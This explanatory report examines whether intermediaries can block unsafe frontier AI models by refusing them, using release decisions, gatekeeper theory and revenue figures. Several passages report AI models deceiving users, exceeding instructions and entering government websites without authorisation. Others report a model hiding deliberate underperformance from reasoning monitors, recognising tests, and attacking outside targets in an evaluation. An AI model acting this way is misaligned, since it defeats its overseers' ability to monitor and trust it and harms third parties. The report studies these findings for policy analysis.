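# Can cloud providers, app stores and business customers stop unsafe AI models by refusing them?

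## The companies between a model's developer and its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release; the best-known developers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some people use a frontier model directly, in an app that the developer runs. Others reach it through an intermediary: a cloud provider that offers models to business customers, an app store that distributes the developer's app to phones, a software firm that sells a product with the model inside, or an employer that buys access for its staff. Any of these intermediaries can refuse to distribute a particular model, build it into a product or buy access to it.

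That power to decline could in principle act as a check on developers. If a developer released a model that its business partners thought unsafe, they could refuse it, and the developer would lose customers. How well the check works depends on what the partners can find out about a model, what the law lets them do, how much their refusal costs the developer, and whether several can refuse together.

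### Four routes from training to a user

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides AI supply chains into six roles. Infrastructure providers supply chips, data centres and cloud computing. Data providers supply the material for training and testing. Model providers train the models. Specialist service firms do work such as labelling data, monitoring, or fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a narrower purpose). User-facing companies provide the result to the sixth group, users and consumers, who range from individuals to large organisations. The paper uses "intermediaries" only for the specialist service firms, but cloud providers, app stores, user-facing companies and large buyers matter more to the question of refusal.

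OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which this section uses as an example, on 17 November 2026. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, it appeared simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, in the Codex coding tool and in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. All three belong to OpenAI, so when someone opens ChatGPT in a web browser, no outside company has chosen which models to offer. OpenAI, the user or the user's employer can refuse the model. In principle the owner of the data centre could too, since Hopkins and colleagues note that nearly all AI deployments depend on the big infrastructure companies for computing power. But for a cloud provider, refusing to run a model at all would be much more drastic than leaving it off a list, because every service running on those machines would stop.

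The list in question is the cloud catalogue. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell models alongside storage and databases, and a business customer can pick one and pay for it on its ordinary cloud bill. Here the cloud provider decides whether to list the model, and the customer's own administrators decide whether to switch it on. (A customer who finds a model missing can often get it from another cloud or from the developer.)

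Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their app stores, and can reject or remove them. But the model behind an app usually runs on remote servers, so a developer can switch an app that is already on millions of phones to a new model without submitting anything for review. To block one version of a model, a store would in practice have to block the whole app, and it has no control over the developer's website.

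On the last route, users reach the model through a product made by an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into its own product. The integrator connects to the model through the developer's API or a cloud and sells the product under its own name. Users may not know which model it contains. Hopkins and colleagues give Microsoft's Office Copilot as an example of a service that embeds AI across its users' work. This route has the most points at which an organisation can refuse the model: the cloud provider can decline to list it, the integrator can decline to build it in, and the organisation shopping for software can decline to buy the product. EU law calls the integrator a "downstream provider" and the buying organisation a "deployer", and places duties on both.

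A veto point is a place in the chain where one party's refusal stops the model from going further. Within the built-in route, the veto points come one after another, so any single refusal blocks the product. The four routes run side by side, so a refusal on one leaves the other three open. If a cloud provider had declined GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, for example, it would have kept the model out of its own catalogue, but OpenAI's subscribers were already using it that day.

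Outside companies have even less power to block some models. Google trains the Gemini models and also owns a cloud, an app store and a suite of office software, so a Gemini model can reach users by all four routes without going through another company. Google's own managers hold the veto at each point. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download. A cloud provider can decline to host the model and an integrator can decline to build on it, but neither can stop a third party with the right hardware from running it.

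### The forms of refusal

Refusal covers more than a flat no. In rising order of severity, an intermediary can impose:

1. Conditions. The intermediary takes the model only after changes or on certain terms, such as an added filter, a disabled feature or a contractual promise about testing.
2. Delay. It holds the model back until its own tests are finished or the developer supplies more evidence.
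3. Restricted access. It offers the model to some customers or for some uses, for instance as a preview for approved accounts.
4. Rejection of an update. It keeps the version it has and declines the new one.
5. Withdrawal. It removes a model that it already offers.
6. An organisation-wide ban. It forbids the model, or everything the developer makes, throughout the organisation, and sometimes among its suppliers as well.

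These decisions are ordered roughly by how much of the relationship each one cuts off, which does not always match how much it hurts. New models now come out so quickly that a delayed one may be replaced before an intermediary offers it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A cloud provider that spent ten weeks on tests would have skipped a version altogether. An intermediary that rejects an update to a hosted model can stay on the old version only as long as the developer keeps that version running.

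The forms also differ in when they protect people. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish prevention, which mitigates a harm before it happens, from recourse, which halts a harm already under way. Delaying or rejecting an update is preventive. Withdrawal usually comes after something has gone wrong in public. By then the intermediary no longer has to predict how the model will behave, but some of the damage is done.

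Developers can also do most of these things to their customers. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program on 2 September. The program gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's most advanced cyber defence tools. Under the strict terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, including their security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell the access. A developer that rejects an applicant under such terms, or closes the account of a customer who breaks them, is controlling its customers. This differs from refusal as a check on developers, in which a customer or distributor turns away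 the developer's model. The two are easy to confuse in news reports because in both cases a company "loses access" to a model for safety reasons.

An integrator that objects to one version of a model still depends on the developer for the rest of its service. Hopkins and colleagues write that applications built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another, and that developers make switching harder by bundling tools and specialised features. The developer can usually replace one customer more easily than the customer can rebuild its product.

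### Who decides on a release

Usually, the developer alone decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Two decisions at the end of September 2026 show how this works when the developer is careful.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. It also failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken, according to reports cited in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). Jain described the underlying problem as a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of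 its task and getting it to keep working when it meets an obstacle.

OpenAI delayed its latest model because of concerns among its own researchers, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, entered government websites without authorisation.

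Beaumont called the decision a delay, while other reporters wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions are partly right. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI dropped the version but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the announcement.

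Google's decision came two days after OpenAI's. On 30 September it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, in Hürriyet Daily News, gave misuse by hackers as the reason. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and said that it would gather feedback from testers before a wide release. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next. On 13 October, thirteen days after the first announcement, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers,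 enterprises, scientists and consumers.

Google was worried about what hackers might do with a model that worked as intended. A cloud provider can reduce that risk itself by checking who its customers are and watching for abuse. OpenAI was worried about how its model behaved. An intermediary can partly restrict a model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions, for example by denying it access to live systems, but retraining it is normally the developer's job.

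None of these reporters names a cloud provider, app store or business customer that asked OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back or asked Google to restrict Argon, but a large partner might have complained in private. The reported customer pressure was against holding Astra back. Jackson noted that users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Google did want feedback from the cybersecurity firms and experts who tested Argon early, but it chose them, set the terms, and could have released the model over their objections.

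Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision, which he called "seemingly unilateral", but argued that no private company should be the one making it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it seemingly left officials uninformed for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data. His argument was mainly about incentives, though. Having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and a developer that holds back gives its rivals, who may be less scrupulous, a chance to get ahead. Jackson also addressed the suspicion that OpenAI had shelved the model to drum up interest. He thought that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would make the announcement a poor advertisement.

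His remedy was a regulatory framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. US arrangements in autumn 2026 fell well short of that. In June, according to Hürriyet Daily News, the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, but the vetting process the government set up afterwards was voluntary.

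Intermediaries are an attractive second line of defence because they already exist and can turn a model down without a new statute. A cloud provider decides every month what to list, and a bank decides what software its staff may use. Their spending also gives them leverage. Hopkins and colleagues write that large enterprise users can exert notable influence over the companies that supply models and infrastructure, but this leaves open how often they use it for the sake of safety. According to the same paper, users often have limited visibility into what happens upstream, and the customer bears the costs of switching. Intermediaries also face the incentives that worried Jackson, since a cloud provider earns money from every popular model it lists and loses business to its competitors if it leaves one out.

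### Keeping a model out, and changing what the developer does

Asking whether refusal works combines two separate questions. The first is whether an intermediary can keep a model out of its own channel (any single route by which the model reaches users). The second is whether doing so changes what the developer builds or releases.

To keep a model out, an intermediary has to know that there is something to refuse, and it may not know this when a developer can swap the model behind an app or an API. It also needs a contract and a legal position that allow it to refuse, and a way to enforce the decision on its own staff and customers. For example, a hospital's ban on a chatbot fails if doctors use the chatbot on their own phones, or if the next update of the records software includes the same model.

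Whether a refusal changes the developer's behaviour depends on how much money the developer loses. If most of the refused business moves to the developer's website or to another cloud, the developer has little reason to change. The share it recovers this way is called diversion. High diversion can make even a perfectly enforced refusal irrelevant to the developer, though the refuser may still have good reasons for it. The hospital, for example, has protected its own patients whatever OpenAI does next.

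A company can also make a model safer for every user without blocking it. A cloud provider, for example, might accept a model on condition that the developer fix a fault, and the developer might fix it for everyone because maintaining two versions is a nuisance.

The September decisions suggest how a developer's behaviour would have to change. OpenAI withheld a version and went back to work on its faults. Google kept a model from the public for thirteen days while selected outsiders tried it. An intermediary would act as a full check, rather than just make a purchasing decision by leaving a model off its own list, if it got a developer that had planned an immediate release to do either of these things.

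## When a refusal costs a developer enough to matter

An auditor who declines to sign a company's accounts can stop it from selling shares to the public, because the law requires the signature. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the title term for people who prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. He asked when the law should make them liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but did not commit and do not mainly profit from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

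Kraakman gave four conditions for this kind of liability to make sense. He meant them for lawmakers, but they also show where AI intermediaries resemble auditors and where they don't.

1. *The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.* Frontier developers are easy to find and can pay large fines, so ordinary penalties should work better on them than on a fly-by-night fraudster. But a model could do more damage than any company can pay for. And releasing a model that deceives its users may break no specific law, in which case the intermediary has to invent the standard as well as enforce it.
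2. *Gatekeepers lack enough private reason to act.* A cloud provider has some reason to refuse a dangerous model, since it fears lawsuits and angry customers, but it also earns a fee on every sale. If this condition holds, lawmakers have a case for stepping in, and voluntary refusal is likely to be too rare.
3. *Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and wherever else it could go.* AI intermediaries fall furthest short here. A developer that one cloud turns away has other clouds and its own website.
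4. *The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.* A cloud can test a model before listing it, but a fault that appears only in long or unusual tasks takes a lot of testing to find.

Gatekeepers have lost power before when wrongdoers could go elsewhere. Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers would want to restrain clients who sue for tactical advantage, and whether clients would let them. His answer depended largely on how easily clients could switch lawyers. Outside lawyers could refuse while clients found it hard to judge legal work and costly to change firms. Outside lawyers lost much of that power once companies hired in-house lawyers who could shop around.

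### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a product that gets worse by no longer buying it, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for changes, which he called voice. Withdrawing a model from a catalogue is exit, while accepting it on condition that the developer fixes a fault is voice. Voice has more influence if the developer believes that exit will follow. Apple's threat to remove Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from its App Store combined the two. Kraakman made a similar distinction between bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, and chaperones, who watch over them in a continuing relationship.

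When customers leave, the developer loses revenue but may not learn why. It may conclude that its prices were too high when the real reason was safety. Customers who complain can tell it what to fix. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, leave first. If the most careful banks and hospitals drop a model, its developer is left with customers who care less about safety.

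He also pointed out that exit puts no pressure on an industry whose firms merely swap dissatisfied customers. If the OpenAI users who promised in September to move to Anthropic did so, and just as many people unhappy with Anthropic's safety record moved to OpenAI, neither company would lose revenue.

### When every approval counts, and when one is enough

Suppose that *n* companies decide independently whether to refuse a model, and that each refuses with probability *p*. If the model needs approval from all of them, one refusal stops it, so the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it needs only one approval, all of them have to refuse, and the chance is *p*ⁿ. With four companies that each refuse half the time, the chance is about 94% in the first case and 6% in the second.

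AI distribution mixes the two arrangements. On the built-in route, if a cloud, an integrator and a buyer each independently refuse half the time, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one refuses. On the developer's own website, the chance of an outside refusal is zero. The chance that refusals close every route is the product of the chances for each route, so it is also zero. If a developer sells directly, outsiders can make a release less profitable but cannot stop it, unless the developer's data-centre suppliers switch off the machines.

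The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied the case where one approval is enough in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined several well-meaning people, each able to take an action alone, such as publishing dangerous research, and each making a fallible estimate of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts, so the group acts more often than it should, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

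Cloud catalogues have the same structure. Suppose a model is too dangerous to list, and each cloud has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With four independent clouds, the chance that at least one lists it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, even if none of them is reckless. Requiring every company's approval makes the opposite mistake more likely. If a safe model needs approval from four companies, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing it, at least one will block it about 59% of the time.

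Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone. A cloud that followed this advice would treat a rival's refusal as evidence of danger. Its sales staff would more likely see a chance to win the rival's customers, who now need somewhere else to buy the model. Their argument also assumes that everyone wants the best outcome for the world and errs only by accident. A cloud's fee gives it a reason to err on the side of listing, so the problem is probably worse than the arithmetic implies.

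All of these figures assume that the companies decide independently. If all four always made the same decision, a 50% refusal rate would stop the model half the time, whether the developer needed one approval or all four. If a common cause determines all four decisions half the time and the companies decide independently otherwise, the chance of stopping the model is about 28% when the developer needs one approval and 72% when it needs all four. Correlation therefore makes refusal more effective among competing clouds and less effective along a chain of companies that must all approve.

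But the effect of correlation between clouds' decisions depends on its cause. A public scandal or a government order can lead every cloud to refuse a model at once. Clouds that all rely on the same system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards, will all miss a fault that the developer missed or left out, so none of them will refuse the model because of it.

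### The developer's loss

Since refusals can rarely close every route, their effect depends mostly on money. The developer's loss from a set of refusals is roughly

L = R × Σ sᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

where R is the developer's revenue over the period of the refusal, sᵢ is the share of it that came through refused channel *i*, and dᵢ is the diversion from that channel, written as a fraction (0.8 for 80%). The symbol Σ means adding up the result for every refused channel.

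Suppose an intermediary threatens to refuse a model unless the developer repairs it. The repair costs C, and the developer thinks the intermediary will carry out the threat with probability *q*. A developer that cares only about money will make the repair when *q*L is greater than C.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10bn a year, 20% of which ($2bn) comes through one channel, and repairing its model would cost $1bn. The developer is certain that the threat of refusal is real (*q* = 1). If 80% of the channel's business would move elsewhere, refusal costs the developer $0.4bn, so it leaves the model as it is. If only 20% would move, refusal costs $1.6bn, so the developer pays for the repair. At 50% diversion, the loss equals the cost of the repair. Even when diversion is low, doubt about the threat can lead the developer not to repair the model. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that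 the intermediary will back down, the expected loss at 20% diversion falls to $0.8bn, which is less than the repair would cost.

Several complications change these figures.

If the same channel closes for ten weeks instead of a year, the developer's loss at 20% diversion falls to about $0.3bn. An intermediary that delays a model for testing therefore puts much less pressure on the developer than one that bans it, unless ten weeks is most of the model's time on sale.

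The intermediary must also be willing to lift the refusal once the developer repairs the model. If it would refuse either way, the refusal gives the developer no reason to make the repair. Strictly, then, *q* is the extra chance of refusal from leaving the model unrepaired.

The share of business diverted elsewhere depends on who else refuses. Suppose that two clouds each bring in 20% of the $10bn. If one refuses and 80% of its business moves to the other cloud or directly to the developer, the developer loses $0.4bn. If both refuse and only 20% of their combined business moves, it loses $3.2bn, eight times as much. This gives companies that refuse a strong reason to act together, though competition law limits how far they can.

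The formula also leaves out reputation. If a well-known cloud provider publicly calls a model unsafe, it may scare off customers on channels that still offer the model, so the developer could lose more than L. A repair may also prevent accidents that would have cost the developer money, which would make C smaller than the engineering bill.

### The refuser's loss

A developer estimates *q* partly from what the refuser would lose by refusing. A cloud provider that drops a popular model loses its fee on those sales, unless the customer picks another model from the same catalogue. Some customers may also move their storage and databases elsewhere, which could cost the provider far more than the fee. But the provider also avoids any harm, liability and embarrassment the model would have caused it. If the developer can see that the provider would lose more by refusing the model than by listing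 it, the developer has little reason to believe the threat.

A business customer that refuses a model mostly faces disruption. PitchBook (2026), in research written for investors, described Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as built so deeply into customers' software pipelines and compliance systems that swapping the model would not dislodge the tool. Such a customer would find it painful to refuse a new version of Claude, which makes its threats to do so less believable. The same dependence weakens a cloud's refusal, because a customer that cannot easily give up Claude will follow it to another cloud.

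### How many clouds carry each model

Customers can switch clouds most easily when rivals sell the same model, and by late 2026 they often did. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google began offering GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to selected business customers in October, which put OpenAI's models on all three large US clouds. Customers outside defence work could already get Anthropic's Claude on all three, through Microsoft's Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Grok is also on more than one cloud.

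A customer whose cloud declined GPT-6 Astra could therefore look for it at two other clouds or at OpenAI. However, Pogorelec notes that spending on OpenAI's models through Google counts towards the total customers have already committed to spend with Google Cloud. If Google dropped the models, a customer could buy them elsewhere, but that spending would no longer count towards its commitment.

The same catalogue also makes it easy to change developers. Google's customers can switch between models based on performance, speed and cost, and pay for all of them on one invoice. If Google dropped GPT-6 Astra, many would probably try Gemini or Claude before opening an account with another cloud, and OpenAI would lose their business. Offering many models on one cloud therefore lowers diversion, which works against the increase from selling one model on many clouds. Which effect is stronger depends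 on whether customers are more attached to their cloud or to their model. A firm that sorts customer emails with AI is probably more attached to its cloud, but a software team that has built its working day around Claude Code may well be more attached to the model.

### Anthropic's sales through the clouds

The best public figures on channels come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as a step towards going public. Reuters had obtained an earlier, confidential version in September. The revenue figures below are from the October filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The cloud shares for 2023 to 2025 are from Reuters' reporting, as relayed in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), and the share for 2026 is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The last column is revenue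 multiplied by cloud share.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | about $5m |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | about $124m |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | 47% | about $2.2bn |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29bn | 48% | about $7.8bn |

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through clouds more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, then levelled off. This share is slightly overstated, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through a cloud as its own revenue and books the cloud's cut as a marketing cost. That cut was about $351m in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Excluding it would lower the cloud share for that year to about 43%.

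The formula gives very different answers at Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $68bn a year. Suppose one cloud brings in half of Anthropic's cloud sales, or 24% of its total revenue. A year's refusal by that cloud would cost Anthropic about $3.3bn even at 80% diversion. A repair costing $1bn would be worth making unless diversion was above about 94%.

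That result assumes that the cost of the repair stays fixed as revenue grows. The assumption is reasonable if the repair is a few months of engineering. If the repair means withholding a new model from everyone, the cost is mainly lost sales, which grow with the company. In the earlier example, the repair cost a tenth of annual revenue. At the same proportion, Anthropic's repair would cost $6.8bn, and a refusal by the cloud with 24% of its sales would lead Anthropic to make the repair only if diversion was below 58%. So a large cloud should find it much easier to get a filter added or a setting changed than to get a launch postponed.

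The figures also contain some evidence about diversion, though no one has published a direct measurement. Anthropic told investors it believes no single organisation could easily copy the market reach it gets from selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to 龙. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to talk up its partnerships, but if the statement is true, a good part of the clouds' Claude business would not move to Anthropic's own website if the clouds refused the model. Billing is a further obstacle, because customers who moved to direct sales would have to set up new payment arrangements. At the end of 2025 Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909m that customers owed Anthropic.

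Anthropic would also avoid the cloud's fee on any sale it won back directly. In the $2bn example, a developer that paid a 16% fee kept $1.68bn. If 80% of the business returned as direct sales, it would take in $1.6bn, only $80m less, before counting any change in its computing and selling costs. When diversion to direct sales is high, a refusal may therefore cost the developer very little.

How quickly a loss would hurt depends on a developer's other bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of how much its customers use. Rijo reports that its commitments and leases came to about $895bn in the November version of the filing. But Anthropic held $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could wait out a long refusal. Growth would also hide much of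 the damage. At 80% diversion, losing the cloud in the example would have cut revenue by about $0.8bn in a quarter when it rose by $5.4bn.

### Large customers and small ones

Most individual buyers are too small to have this kind of influence. Rijo reports that, at the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10m. Anthropic's total revenue over those months was about $35bn, so a customer spending $10m accounted for less than 0.03% of it. Such a customer can protect itself by refusing a model, but the lost revenue would hardly affect Anthropic.

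A few customers are much larger. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In 2026 no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the top five together made up about a quarter. McEachran gives the 2026 period as January to September, but the accounts in the October filing ended on 30 June. Anthropic had become less dependent on any one customer, while its dependence on the clouds stayed about the same.

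*Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed that the two customers that each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but it stresses that this is speculation. Both tools would be well placed to refuse Claude because they offered models from several developers, so users could have switched to a rival's model in the same menu. At 2025 revenue, each 12% customer was worth about $550m to Anthropic. If the guess is right, a refusal by either tool could have cost Anthropic a large part of that, because few users would probably have left the tool to keep using Claude.

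Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. To change this, Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. In June it had about $10.8bn of contracted business still to deliver, less than it earned in the following three months. A customer with a fixed minimum can still refuse a model, but it keeps paying the minimum, so its refusal costs Anthropic little until the contract ends.

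### Clouds that own part of the developer

Amazon and Google would lose more than fees if they refused Claude. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). McEachran put the company's expected value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At the lower figure, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220bn. A refusal that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would then cost Amazon about $2.2bn, more than six times what Amazon and Google together earned in fees from selling Claude in 2025.

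Anthropic is also one of Amazon's and Google's biggest cloud customers. It has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon's cloud by April 2036, EconoTimes reports, and about $121bn with Google's, according to Rijo. Leaving Claude out of a catalogue would not necessarily end those contracts, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to pay for them. A threat from either cloud to stop selling Claude for a long time is therefore hard to believe, unless the model was dangerous enough to threaten the cloud itself. A threat to delay one version for a few weeks is more plausible, because both sides would lose less.

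Amazon and Google cannot use a shareholder vote to demand safer releases either, because the stock they hold generally carries no votes. They can still complain in private, and the developer will listen to a large shareholder that also supplies its computing power.

If Google refused to offer Claude, customers might buy Gemini instead, which would partly offset these losses. That makes a threat from Google more believable, but it also gives Anthropic reason to suspect that a safety complaint is really about market share.

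### Open weights

Refusal is much less effective against an open-weight model, because anyone with the right hardware can run it or host it for others. If each of fifty possible hosts independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all fifty refuse is about 0.5%. Diversion, measured in users rather than revenue, therefore approaches 100%. It may not reach 100%, because large models need expensive machines. A small clinic without such machines would lose access if the few hosts that met its privacy rules all refused.

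Refusers have little financial leverage over a developer that publishes its model's weights. A host that downloads the weights may pay the developer nothing, in which case the developer loses no revenue when that host drops the model. The formula still applies to the developer's revenue from its own paid service and from any host that pays it for a licence or support. A repair also does less good than it would for a hosted model, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

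Open-weight models also affect what happens when a cloud provider refuses a closed model. If a provider stopped offering Claude, a business customer might install an open-weight model instead of buying Claude elsewhere. Anthropic would lose the sale, so the refusal would put more pressure on it. But the customer's own users might be no safer, since whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the model's developer cannot see how it is used.

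## What an intermediary can find out before it decides

An intermediary that wants a developer to fix a model must first know what is wrong with it. The developer knows the most, and publishes some of what it knows in the model's system card. Intermediaries can also learn from outside evaluators, documents that EU law requires, their own tests, and incident reports.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

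OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its system card the same day. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. In a later update, it promised to publish more detail about its tests when the model launched. A cloud provider that wanted to sell Astra from the first day therefore had to decide without the full test results, unless OpenAI shared them privately.

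OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of the company's earlier models had reached. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they had the model attack the official version, which it broke into after another 12 hours.

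The card also compares Astra's behaviour with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Harmful outcomes in deliberately tricky office tasks, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Success of hidden malicious instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
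| Success at following an order to change its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Replayed coding tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra is the safer model on the first three measurements, but the last two make it harder to be sure of that. Frontier models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misconduct. A model that can control what it writes there can keep those signs out.

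OpenAI tested this by telling both models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. But most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better at catching blatant misconduct, and in one test they caught every attack.

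### What outside evaluators added

Outside evaluators can look for faults that the developer's tests miss. In one hacking test, OpenAI planted bait systems that Astra had no permission to attack, and the model left them alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a different exercise, in which a simulated internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. A business customer can act on that result by writing explicit limits into every task.

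The evaluators' findings did not always match OpenAI's. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The difference may come from the set-up, since OpenAI gave Astra the source code and up to 64 helper agents. A cloud provider judging how much damage a customer could do with Astra would want to know which set-up was closer to what it planned to sell.

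Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The UK institute did not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model when it works as an agent. Both sets of findings appeared in OpenAI's card, so most customers learned of them only on release day.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its test results may not predict how it will behave in actual use. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, it did so in 50.6% of samples. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the model's low rate of misconduct substantial evidence either way.

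A model can also look more dangerous than it is because it recognises a test. Astra often considered that the UK institute's exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

OpenAI tried to allow for test awareness by leaving out every coding task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still committed about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is useful evidence, but the method misses any test awareness that the models don't write down, and Astra's reasoning is often short or nearly empty.

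Intermediaries have one advantage here because they can test models on real work. OpenAI built its coding test from real staff conversations with several models, and only 0.76% of those conversations showed signs of test awareness. A bank could give a new model copies of last month's tasks, block it from sending anything or moving money, and compare its actions with those of the current model. The more closely the copies resemble ordinary work, the fewer clues the model has that it is being tested.

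### What three companies could conclude

A cloud provider could conclude from the card that criminals would want Astra, and that it should check its customers' identities and watch for abuse. It could not tell who would watch for abuse on its own service. OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour covers ChatGPT, Codex and its Responses API, a list that does not include other companies' clouds. The provider would also have wanted the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leaders based their decision on. OpenAI published only a summary, partly because the full report could help attackers. A large cloud provider might get the report under a confidentiality agreement, since OpenAI had already shown some of its unpublished biological threat scenarios to selected outsiders. Google had at least four weeks to ask for this information before it began offering Astra to selected customers in October.

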